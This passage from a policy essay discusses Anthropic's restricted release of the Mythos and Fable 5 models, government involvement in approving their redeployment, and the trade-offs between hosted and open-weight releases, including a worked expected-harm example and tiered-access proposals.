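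A warning that brings good publicity can still be true, so the evidence matters more than the motive. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were largely speculative, whereas Mythos Preview had found flaws that other people could confirm. For many flaws that developers had not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash to verify that it had them in April and has not changed them since. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, supported the restriction. The Decoder reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, had independently noticed AI-generated security reports go from mostly worthless to useful.

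This evidence rebuts the charge that Anthropic invented the danger, but it doesn't show whether two months of restricted access was the right response, or whether the company would have been as cautious with a model it was ready to sell to everyone.

### Who should decide

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI laboratories can now change global security faster than states can design regulations. A company that restricts a model decides which hospitals, banks and countries can protect themselves first, and the people affected have no say in the decision. The companies seem uneasy about this. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might take over large cybersecurity projects, and it thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

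The Fable 5 order shows that a government can also decide badly, or at least opaquely. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the biggest lesson was the lack of a set process for such approvals. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

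The Knight First Amendment Institute has published an argument that extraordinary government action of this kind should have to meet a high bar. According to the argument, AI can be misused, but preventing the spread of nuclear weapons came at enormous cost and was feasible partly because those weapons need enriched uranium. Model weights are files that anyone with a copy can share. This is a good reason to doubt that governments can keep an AI capability from spreading for long, but a weaker objection to temporarily restricting a model that runs only on its developer's computers. A law could require any company or government that imposes such a restriction to publish its reasons, set a review date and let excluded users appeal.

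### Releases that cannot be undone

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening and adjust its filters afterwards, but nobody can do either with downloaded copies of an open-weight model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore treats the release decision as determining whether anyone can enforce later safeguards. It also warns that people can defeat technical locks on model weights. The European Union partly exempts openly released models from its rules, although their publishers have the least control after release.

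The difference can be very large even if both kinds of developer are equally likely to make a mistake. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a new model has an undiscovered ability that would cause $2 billion of harm a month. If a company that hosts the model notices and blocks the ability after one month, the expected harm is $100 million. If the weights are public and it takes three years for defences to make the ability harmless, the expected harm is $3.6 billion.

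*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that the most capable systems should be available only through hosted services or formal agreements, with identity checks, usage records and revocable access. Less capable models could remain widely accessible. Such a rule protects against unknown abilities, but it also lets whoever runs the service cut users off. A foreign customer who lost access to Fable 5 in June may think the main advantage of an open-weight model is that nobody can recall it.

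A developer can reduce the danger by offering a model on its own computers before publishing the weights. DeepSeek's policy permits this. A few months of hosted use would reveal common kinds of abuse while the company could still respond, but much less about rare attacks or what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.
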